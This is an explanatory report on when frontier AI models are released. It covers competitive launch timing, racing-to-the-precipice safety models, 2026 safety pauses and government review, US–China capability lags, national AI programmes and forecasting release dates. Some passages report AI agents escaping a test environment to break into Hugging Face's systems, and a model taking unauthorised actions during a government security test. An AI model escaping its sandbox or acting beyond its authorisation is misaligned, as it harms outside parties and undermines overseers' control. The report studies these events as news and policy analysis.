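A simple rule follows. A developer should launch once another week's work would add less value than the weekly chance of being overtaken multiplied by the value it would then lose. Models that take the lead have typically held it for about seven weeks. If the chance of being overtaken is the same every week, a median of seven weeks implies

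weekly chance = 1 − 0.5^(1/7) ≈ 9.4%,

or about 10%. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, gives about 41 days in the lead, which works out at 11% a week if it is a median.

As an invented example, suppose a launch is worth 100 if the model takes the lead and 40 if a rival has already passed it. Being overtaken lowers the launch's value by 60, so with a 0.094 chance of that each week, a week of waiting loses about 0.094 × 60 = 5.7 on average. If further work would add 12 in the first week, 8 in the second and 5.3 in the third, the developer should work for two more weeks and then launch. If it instead hears that a rival has a 50% chance of launching next week, waiting that week would lose 30 on average, more than the 12 it would gain, so it should launch at once. Rumours like those Faro described could therefore produce a cluster of launches even if the pace of research hasn't changed.

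The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Tunguz finds that AI products keep their customers better than mobile games do but worse than social networks, so a company that falls behind can lose business quickly. The developer of a model that sells on its low price has less to lose from a rival's higher benchmark score and can wait longer. The rule also leaves out the revenue a company forgoes each week before launch. Including that revenue would make the date earlier.

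Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1986 work on product announcements explains why a company might talk about a model before releasing it. In their theory, a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers who have bought the old product are reluctant to switch. Announcing a new product early persuades some customers to wait for it, which can be enough to make it the standard, even when people would have been better off keeping the old one.

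On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that Astra would come "soon", which gave customers about to sign a contract with Anthropic a reason to wait. OpenAI said it made the announcement to be open about the model's risks, and the long discussion of safeguards that came with it supports this. The reason to wait is probably weaker than in Farrell and Saloner's theory, because a business can switch between AI models more easily than between incompatible technical standards.

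### When speed competes with safety

The launch rule counts only what the developer gains or loses. A week of safety testing may add little to a model's sales value even if it prevents serious harm to other people, so a developer following the rule would do too little testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied an extreme version of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

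"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

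Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with one ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then what winning is worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to stay behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader can have a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that safety level to 0.4. If the enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

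Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can make disaster more likely. Extra information can too, because teams that know how close they are to each other have more reason to cut corners. A larger lead reduces that incentive, as the formula shows. Their model assumes a single race with one permanent winner, whereas AI companies sell many models and can lose customers or face government action when one misbehaves. It shows whether competition raises or lowers risk, but its percentages are not estimates of real risk.

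### Testing and training pauses

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best documented case of a company postponing a flagship model over safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in changed the conditions under which OpenAI trained and tested it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
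|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its agents were behind the break-in |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and slowed the model's development |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient |
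| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying subscribers to follow within days |

The release came 27 days after the warning, which is only a rough measure of the delay because OpenAI never published its original release date. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the conclusion to the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results. The company then had to train the model to refuse more hacking requests, build monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and test both.

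A training pause is different from a release delay, though news reports often treat them together. OpenAI held back its large reinforcement learning run meant for future versions of Astra, not the version it was about to release, but the two-week pause did cover some of Astra's own training. A pause can therefore barely change the next launch date and still delay the model after it. Outsiders will find that delay hard to see because no one has announced a date for the later model.

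Some of the new safeguards also slow research permanently. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. It also reports great cost and delay from moving research into more secure systems, with a significant number of projects still waiting to move in mid-August.

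Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the pause in the same week it released Fable 5.1. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the time, this made OpenAI look like the only one of the two that had slowed down.

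### Government review

In 2026 the US government also became a direct cause of delay. On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier, to comply with export controls from the Department of Commerce. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored customers' access the next day, 19 days after the suspension. These dates come from a notice written for Claude, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

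OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next, and Altman told staff that it would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. Officials would approve access one customer at a time during this preview. Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later and presented the arrangement as the quickest way to get there. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that officials had found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that had prompted the restrictions on Anthropic.

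OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes Altman saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, so the government affected the product as well as the date. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* commented that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the administration would let anyone use it. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on the same day as GPT-5.6. Without the government's request, GPT-5.6 would probably have come out earlier and the launches would not have coincided, so official delays can create clusters of releases that look like competition.

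The process was formally voluntary for Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government, but he would not describe that process to Fortune (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the American review, by its own terms, includes no power to approve models in advance, and that Europe has no check before release.

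A company that has just watched the government force a rival's models off the market may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Outsiders can't tell how long the review takes, because neither the government nor the companies have published its steps. They learn of a delay only when someone discloses it, as happened with GPT-5.6.

### When early access is worth the delay

Companies often justify a staged release by saying that defenders need time to fix software before attackers get the same model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find out when this is true and how long the head start should be.

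The developer moves first. It can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers can get it, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over software flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or reconstruct the flaw from the published patch. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model that side is using. Each week the attacker uses an exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of systems without the patch.

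The head start matters because the attacker's steps take less time on average than the defender's. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the attacker's two steps at 0.31 and 0.26, which gives 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks. The defender's first three steps have probabilities of 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37, and shipping takes one week, for a total of about 10.2 weeks. The table also gives the totals for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both sets of calculations cover a single flaw and leave out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch.

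| Who has which model | Average weeks until the exploit is ready | Average weeks until the patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

If both sides get the better model, the defender finishes three weeks sooner and the attacker more than four and a half weeks sooner. The patch is ready before the exploit if only the defender gets the model.

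The full model gives similar results. When the attacker and defender moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 (a loss of 1 is one week of attacks on completely unpatched systems). When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone gives up this benefit, because neither side then has an advantage.

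The developer chooses the head start that gives the defender the largest gain after subtracting a penalty for delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. It cut the defender's losses by 3.5 compared with an immediate public release, while the delay penalty, assumed to be 0.05 a week, came to 1.2. With only one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks.

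Landolt and colleagues then varied the success probabilities at random, with 150 draws for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the step. It is therefore more certain that some head start helps than how many weeks it should last.

The result still rests on uncertain inputs. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly success rates from benchmark results. The cost of delay is also an assumption, and in a simplified example the best head start became shorter as that cost rose. A real developer with a 10% weekly chance of being overtaken might put the cost much higher. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to later work. But if a rival publicly releases an equally capable model in week eight, attackers can use that one, and the remaining 16 weeks of the head start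 no longer protect anyone.

Anthropic's own release was faster than the calculated optimum. It disclosed Mythos on 7 April and gave access to selected partners, including Mozilla, which used it to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. But Fable 5 passed sensitive hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so ordinary users still did not get the full hacking ability. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced security functions to trusted testers. By restricting one ability, both companies could extend the defenders' head start without giving up months of sales.

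### The argument over slowing down together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to "deliberately pace" progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

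The statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party checking that everyone complied.

Their central claim is that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, and the world is hardly safer because the rivals carry on. American companies and officials also fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. Investors have a stake too, since about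 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Critics reply that the companies keep launching soon after their warnings. On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and five days later it released Fable 5. The September launch week came five weeks after "Pacing the Frontier". Altman's warnings about increasingly ominous AI behaviour appeared in *Axios interview* (Allen, 2026) on the morning of the Astra launch. In mid-September Amodei set out a plan for slowing the most advanced development, which Altman backed. Both their companies released new models on 22 September.

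The Next Web considers two explanations. The companies may sincerely want rules that bind both them and their competitors. Or they may be protecting their reputations, since a policy paper costs little while a launch or a stock market filing commits real money. We can't tell which is right from the launches alone, because under either explanation a company would keep releasing models until there is an agreement. The releases of 22 September also didn't break the proposed slowdown, which concerned the most advanced systems. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing yet.

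The summer's pauses are better evidence, and they count against the strongest version of the companies' claim. OpenAI delayed Astra for weeks with no agreement in place, and Anthropic halted some of its training. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause, a benefit of slowing down that a simple prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

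But competition may not allow a delay of much more than a few weeks. With a median lead of seven weeks, a leading company has an 18% chance of being overtaken during a two-week pause, a 33% chance during a four-week pause, and a 92% chance during a six-month pause. The companies' claim is therefore a weak excuse for skipping a few more weeks of tests, but a much better explanation of why none of them has stopped for half a year.

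People who welcomed the pauses disagree about what should follow. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that pacing should mean allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Under her approach, a release would wait until the model met those standards, so even its developer might not know the date in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted them to be predictable and open to outside checks. So far, each company has decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

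## Comparing rival countries and national programmes

American fears of losing the lead to China are realistic only if Chinese models are close behind. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from just over one month to eight months. The estimates differ because analysts use different tests and vary in how they match a Chinese model to an earlier American one.

### Two ways to measure a lag

A lag is how many months one group of models trails another at equal capability. The simplest way to measure it is to take a Chinese model's score, find when an American model first reached that score, and count the months in between. But companies release models in steps, so two models rarely have the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that the analyst then has to pick the nearest American model above or below.

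The choice of which American model to compare against can change the estimated lag by more than three months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Using only those two American models, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind if matched to Gemini 3 Pro and 8.4 months behind if matched to GPT-5. The 5.0-month figure is probably too low, because American developers presumably could have reached 151.6 before they released a model at 153.5. The 8.4-month figure is too high, because Kimi K2.6 scores better than GPT-5. A straight line between the two American models reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months.

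The result also depends on the day of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches Kimi K3.1 Pro to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though neither model had changed. If we date Kimi's release from 23 October, when outsiders could first use it through Moonshot's API, it was 52 days behind at release.

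The other method is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and read the distance between the lines. If the Chinese line is G points below the American one, and the American line rises by g points a year, then

lag in months = 12 × G / g.

This method depends less on the timing of any single launch. It can also estimate how long China will take to reach the current American level, by replacing g with the growth rate of the Chinese line. If Chinese models improve more slowly, that wait is longer than the lag. However, a trend line responds slowly to a real break in the trend. scaling01 prefers trend lines but accepts that they could underrate an unusually strong new model.

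### Seven months, four months and eight points

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model was last at or below its level, treating scores within one point as equal. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

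In Epoch AI's comparison covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points (90% interval 7 to 11).

Those two numbers don't seem to fit together. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points should correspond to 12 × 8/14 = 6.9 months. Even at 15 points a year, they would correspond to 6.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from a lenient matching rule. Epoch AI refits the index to many random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of those refits, it counts as having caught up, even when the closed model is probably better. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rises to six months. The stepwise releases can account for the rest, since this method still matches to the upper step.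 Six months is therefore the better figure to compare with estimates from trend lines.

We also can't subtract four from seven and conclude that China gained three months, because the estimates use different periods, matching rules and models. In 2023 and 2024, the strongest open-weight models were often from Meta, an American company. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap had grown slightly.

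Today most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries is largely the same as comparing open models with closed ones. One exception is Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model. Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it came out on 1 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why user votes show a smaller gap

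Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the leading American and Chinese models scored close together in user votes. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied with the American model GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Arena is a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one.

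A small gap in votes can correspond to a lag of several months. On the Elo scale that vote-based rankings commonly use, a model 20 points ahead wins about 53% of votes, an advantage most users would hardly notice. If the leading score rose by a hypothetical 40 points a year, those 20 points would represent six months of progress.

Votes also depend on what people ask. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes on them can reflect style. Harder tests separate the models much more clearly, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are some of its results (CAISI, 2026).

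| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Translating programs between languages, unpublished (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Someone who used the two models only for help with school mathematics would find them nearly equal. CAISI used trend lines and all nine of its tests to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months.

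CAISI's estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose the tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. Outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, but ARC-AGI-2 comes from a separate foundation and shows a gap of about the same size.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The next leading Chinese model was closer by the same agency's measure. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

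Estimates diverged a month later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" and, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

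scaling01 concluded that China had not caught up. He found a lag of one to three months on the Artificial Analysis index but four to six on the ECI, using a preliminary score he calculated himself. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and these are K3's strengths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Fedasiuk and scaling01 therefore disagree less about K3's results than about which abilities should count.

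| Estimate | Chinese model | Method and measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Trend lines, CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Matching, CAISI's tests | 6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Trend lines, ECI | 6.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Matching, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Matching, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Trend lines, Artificial Analysis index | 2.9 |
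| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Matching, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Matching, Progress Index | 2.1 |

The five rows for Kimi K3 show that the choice of index can matter more than the choice of method. The Progress Index is a newer measure from Artificial Analysis, designed to compare models over time.

After K3, Chinese developers released only lighter "Flash" models for about two months, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released stronger ones. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (roughly, "After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"; 佘, 2026) describes growing doubts in China. Some people suspected that Chinese progress had depended on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and that new American defences had stopped it.

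Moonshot ended the quiet period on 23 October by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 44 to 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) places it two points above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5. 佘 takes the release as evidence against the distillation theory because it came after the American defences were in place, but this evidence is weak, since Moonshot could have gathered data earlier.

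The improvement was also uneven. The score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through coding tasks by itself, but only from 23% to 25% on a set of physics problems. In Moonshot's own comparison on scientific computing tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 38 and Astra 68.

The near-tie lasted only a few weeks. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 index points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The October and December gaps are not quite comparable, since K3.1 Pro's own score had fallen from 55 to about 46, probably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index. But Raschka's figures on the Progress Index also show Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 well ahead, at 368 against K3.1 Pro's 337.

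In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the gap between open and closed models moves in longer cycles too. A leading company jumps ahead by finding a new way to improve models, then others work out how to copy it. In their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are very few to base such a rule on, and in the latest one open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is well over half of 8.5.

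Chinese progress may also be faster than the trend lines predict. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release. By October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5, a model of the same class, on the Progress Index. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because scaling01 was forecasting the ECI, where Kimi K3 looked further from the frontier than it did on the Progress Index.

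### What a lag between releases leaves out

All these estimates compare released models. If American companies hold back their best models for safety work or government review, China seems to catch up even when the gap inside the laboratories hasn't changed. scaling01 thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent progress. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but he believes American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing.

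The lag also varies by subject. In July, the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3's hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Barry used a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity and found that GLM-5.3, a later model, was 6-7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

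The gap may be smaller for attackers than these results suggest. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. So one country's models could be six months ahead in hacking ability while a rival's model is the most useful to criminals.

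### National programmes

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are companies, so their lag is weak evidence of what a state can achieve by funding a model itself. Programmes in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Switzerland have smaller budgets than the leading companies, and mostly produce models much further behind the frontier than those of the three Chinese companies.

| Country | Public support | Main dated releases |
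|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Government research institute and university | Falcon models in May and September 2023, May and December 2024, and May 2025; K2 Think in September 2025; K2 Horizon in September 2026 |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won (roughly $380 million) for competing teams | First models from five teams around the end of December 2025 |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for a wider AI programme, including chips | Two Sarvam models in February 2026 |
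| Switzerland | More than 20 million francs, plus time on a national supercomputer | Apertus in September 2025 |

The Emirates have the longest record. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Epoch AI puts Falcon-40B at about 102 on the ECI and GPT-4 at 126, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The next four Falcon generations followed at intervals of four, eight, seven and five months. The second generation had 180 billion parameters, but the three after it had at most 34 billion, which made them cheaper to run and less likely to reach the frontier.

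Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has a model series called K2, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university built K2 Think on a model from Alibaba, so it didn't have to train its own base model. It released K2 Horizon a year later, in the same week as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

Switzerland's Apertus is further behind the frontier than its release date suggests. Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3 from 2024. Epoch AI's central estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 is 119, below the first GPT-4. If the comparison is right, Apertus came out about two and a half years behind the frontier. But matching the frontier was not the developers' main aim. They published their data and methods as well as the weights, and trained the model on more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh.

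### How state backing affects timing

Unlike a privately funded team, a publicly funded one often has to work to an official calendar. South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to review them every six months, dropping the weaker ones until two remained. All five presented their first models around the end of December, shortly before the first review. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 and gave it access to about 4,000 advanced chips. Sarvam presented two models ten months later at the government's AI summit in New Delhi.

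For programmes like these, the date of the next review or summit is probably a better guide to the next release than the average of past intervals. Official rules can also prohibit the fastest way to build a new model. In January 2026 the Korean ministry dropped the internet company Naver, partly because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Korean teams therefore could not build on Qwen, as the university in Abu Dhabi had done for K2 Think.

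Governments can also slow foreign developers. EconoTimes reports that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November 2026 into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more.

South Korea's programme creates an expectation of regular successors because its target is 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, so teams have to keep improving as those models do. But reviews every six months, or Falcon generations four to eight months apart, are too infrequent to explain why people expect a new flagship within weeks. *Nikkei* reported an average interval of 44 days for nine leading companies.

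National programmes make more sense as a way to meet local needs. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, rate a model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, such as keeping data in the country. The weights vary by buyer. In the paper's examples, a regulated European bank gives trust a weight of 0.35 and national compliance 0.30, while a Silicon Valley start-up gives capability 0.45 and affordability 0.30.

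Suppose a frontier model scores 1.0 on capability, 0.5 on trust, 0.6 on affordability and 0.2 on compliance, and a national model scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 on the same criteria. These scores are invented, and so is the split of the remaining weights: the bank puts 0.20 on capability and 0.15 on affordability, and the start-up puts 0.15 on trust and 0.10 on compliance. The bank then rates the national model higher, at 0.76 against 0.53, and the start-up rates the frontier model higher, at 0.73 against 0.66. A national model can therefore be worth building even if it never comes close to frontier models in capability.

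The calculation leaves out a third option, which is for a bank or government that wants to keep its data at home to download a strong open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would score well on capability and could meet a rule about where data is stored, but it might fail a rule about who trained the model. As such models improve, the case for a national programme depends more on what downloading one can't provide, such as good coverage of a small language, control over the training data, and local researchers who know how to build the next model.

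## Forecasting the date of the next release

Developers seldom give a launch date more than a few days ahead. Anyone who needs a date sooner has to estimate it, usually from the time between the developer's earlier releases. The forecaster writes a question that will have a clear answer, chooses comparable past cases, calculates a base rate from them, accounts for the days that have already passed, adjusts for news, and scores the forecast afterwards. Claude Opus is a good example because Anthropic released five versions of it in 2026 and published the date of each.

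### Wording the question

The question "When is the next Opus coming?" is hard to score, because people can disagree about which models count and whether a limited preview is a release. A better question is "Will Anthropic let ordinary paying customers use an Opus model newer than Opus 5.5 by the end of 5 January 2027, California time?" This specifies the developer, the series, the kind of access and the deadline.

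Even the phrase "an Opus model" in a forecasting question could be disputed if Anthropic changed its names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company's API has reported which line each model belongs to since 1 October, and it returns "opus" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A question can rely on that label instead of the model's name. The condition about access also matters, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 on 9 November but only organisations it has verified can use it.

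### Choosing past cases

The obvious reference class for the next Opus release is the intervals between earlier Opus releases. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes*.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

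The four intervals between the 2026 releases add up to 229 days, for a mean of 57.25 days. Including the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would raise the mean to 60.4 days and change the results below only slightly.

The right reference class depends on which release is being forecast. Between 5 February and 9 November, Anthropic released 12 Claude models to ordinary customers, an average of 25 days apart, including the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku and the more expensive Fable. That average helps in forecasting the next Claude of any kind but is a poor guide to the next Opus. For a developer with only one or two past intervals, it is safer to use data from similar companies, for instance by starting from the 44-day average that *Nikkei* found across nine of them.

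### The simplest formula

Suppose a release is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was. If the mean interval is m days, the chance on any one day is about 1/m. The chance of getting through t days without a release is then about (1 − 1/m)^t, which is very close to e^(−t/m). The chance of a release within t days is therefore

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m).

For Opus, the chance of a new version within 30 days is

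1 − e^(−30/57.25) ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

The formula requires only one number from past releases and works for any deadline. The time since the last release doesn't affect the forecast. The chance of a release in the next 30 days is 41% whether 20 or 200 days have passed without one.

That is hard to believe for Opus. Every interval in the table is at least 42 days, presumably because a new version takes time to train and test. The formula therefore overestimates the chance of a release just after a launch and, if Anthropic keeps to its usual pace, underestimates it once the usual interval has nearly passed.

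### Regular and bunched releases

A quick way to check whether the formula suits a series is to divide the standard deviation of the intervals (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) by the mean. If a release is equally likely every day, the ratio is about 1. A much lower ratio means the releases are regular, and a higher one means they come in bunches. For the four Opus intervals, the ratio is 11.6/57.25 ≈ 0.20, so they are far more regular than the formula assumes.

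For the 12 Claude launches together, the ratio is 0.64, and the formula fits much better. It gives a 70% chance of a launch within 30 days, and seven of the 11 intervals (64%) were that short. Mixing several series often has this effect, because the launches in one fall at roughly random points in the schedules of the others.

When releases are bunched, the formula errs in the opposite direction, giving too low a chance of another release soon after a launch and too high a chance later. For example, a hypothetical developer might have intervals of 5, 5, 5 and 105 days, which average 30. The formula gives a 21% chance of another release within a week of a launch, although three of the four intervals were that short. Ten days after a launch, it still gives 21% for the next week, but the only interval that lasted that long continued for another 95 days.

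One remedy is to use the observed intervals directly. To estimate the chance of an Opus release within 30 days, a forecaster can count how many of the four past intervals were 30 days or shorter. None were, but a forecast of 0% would be far too confident. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one to the count and two to the total, which gives 1/6, or 17%.

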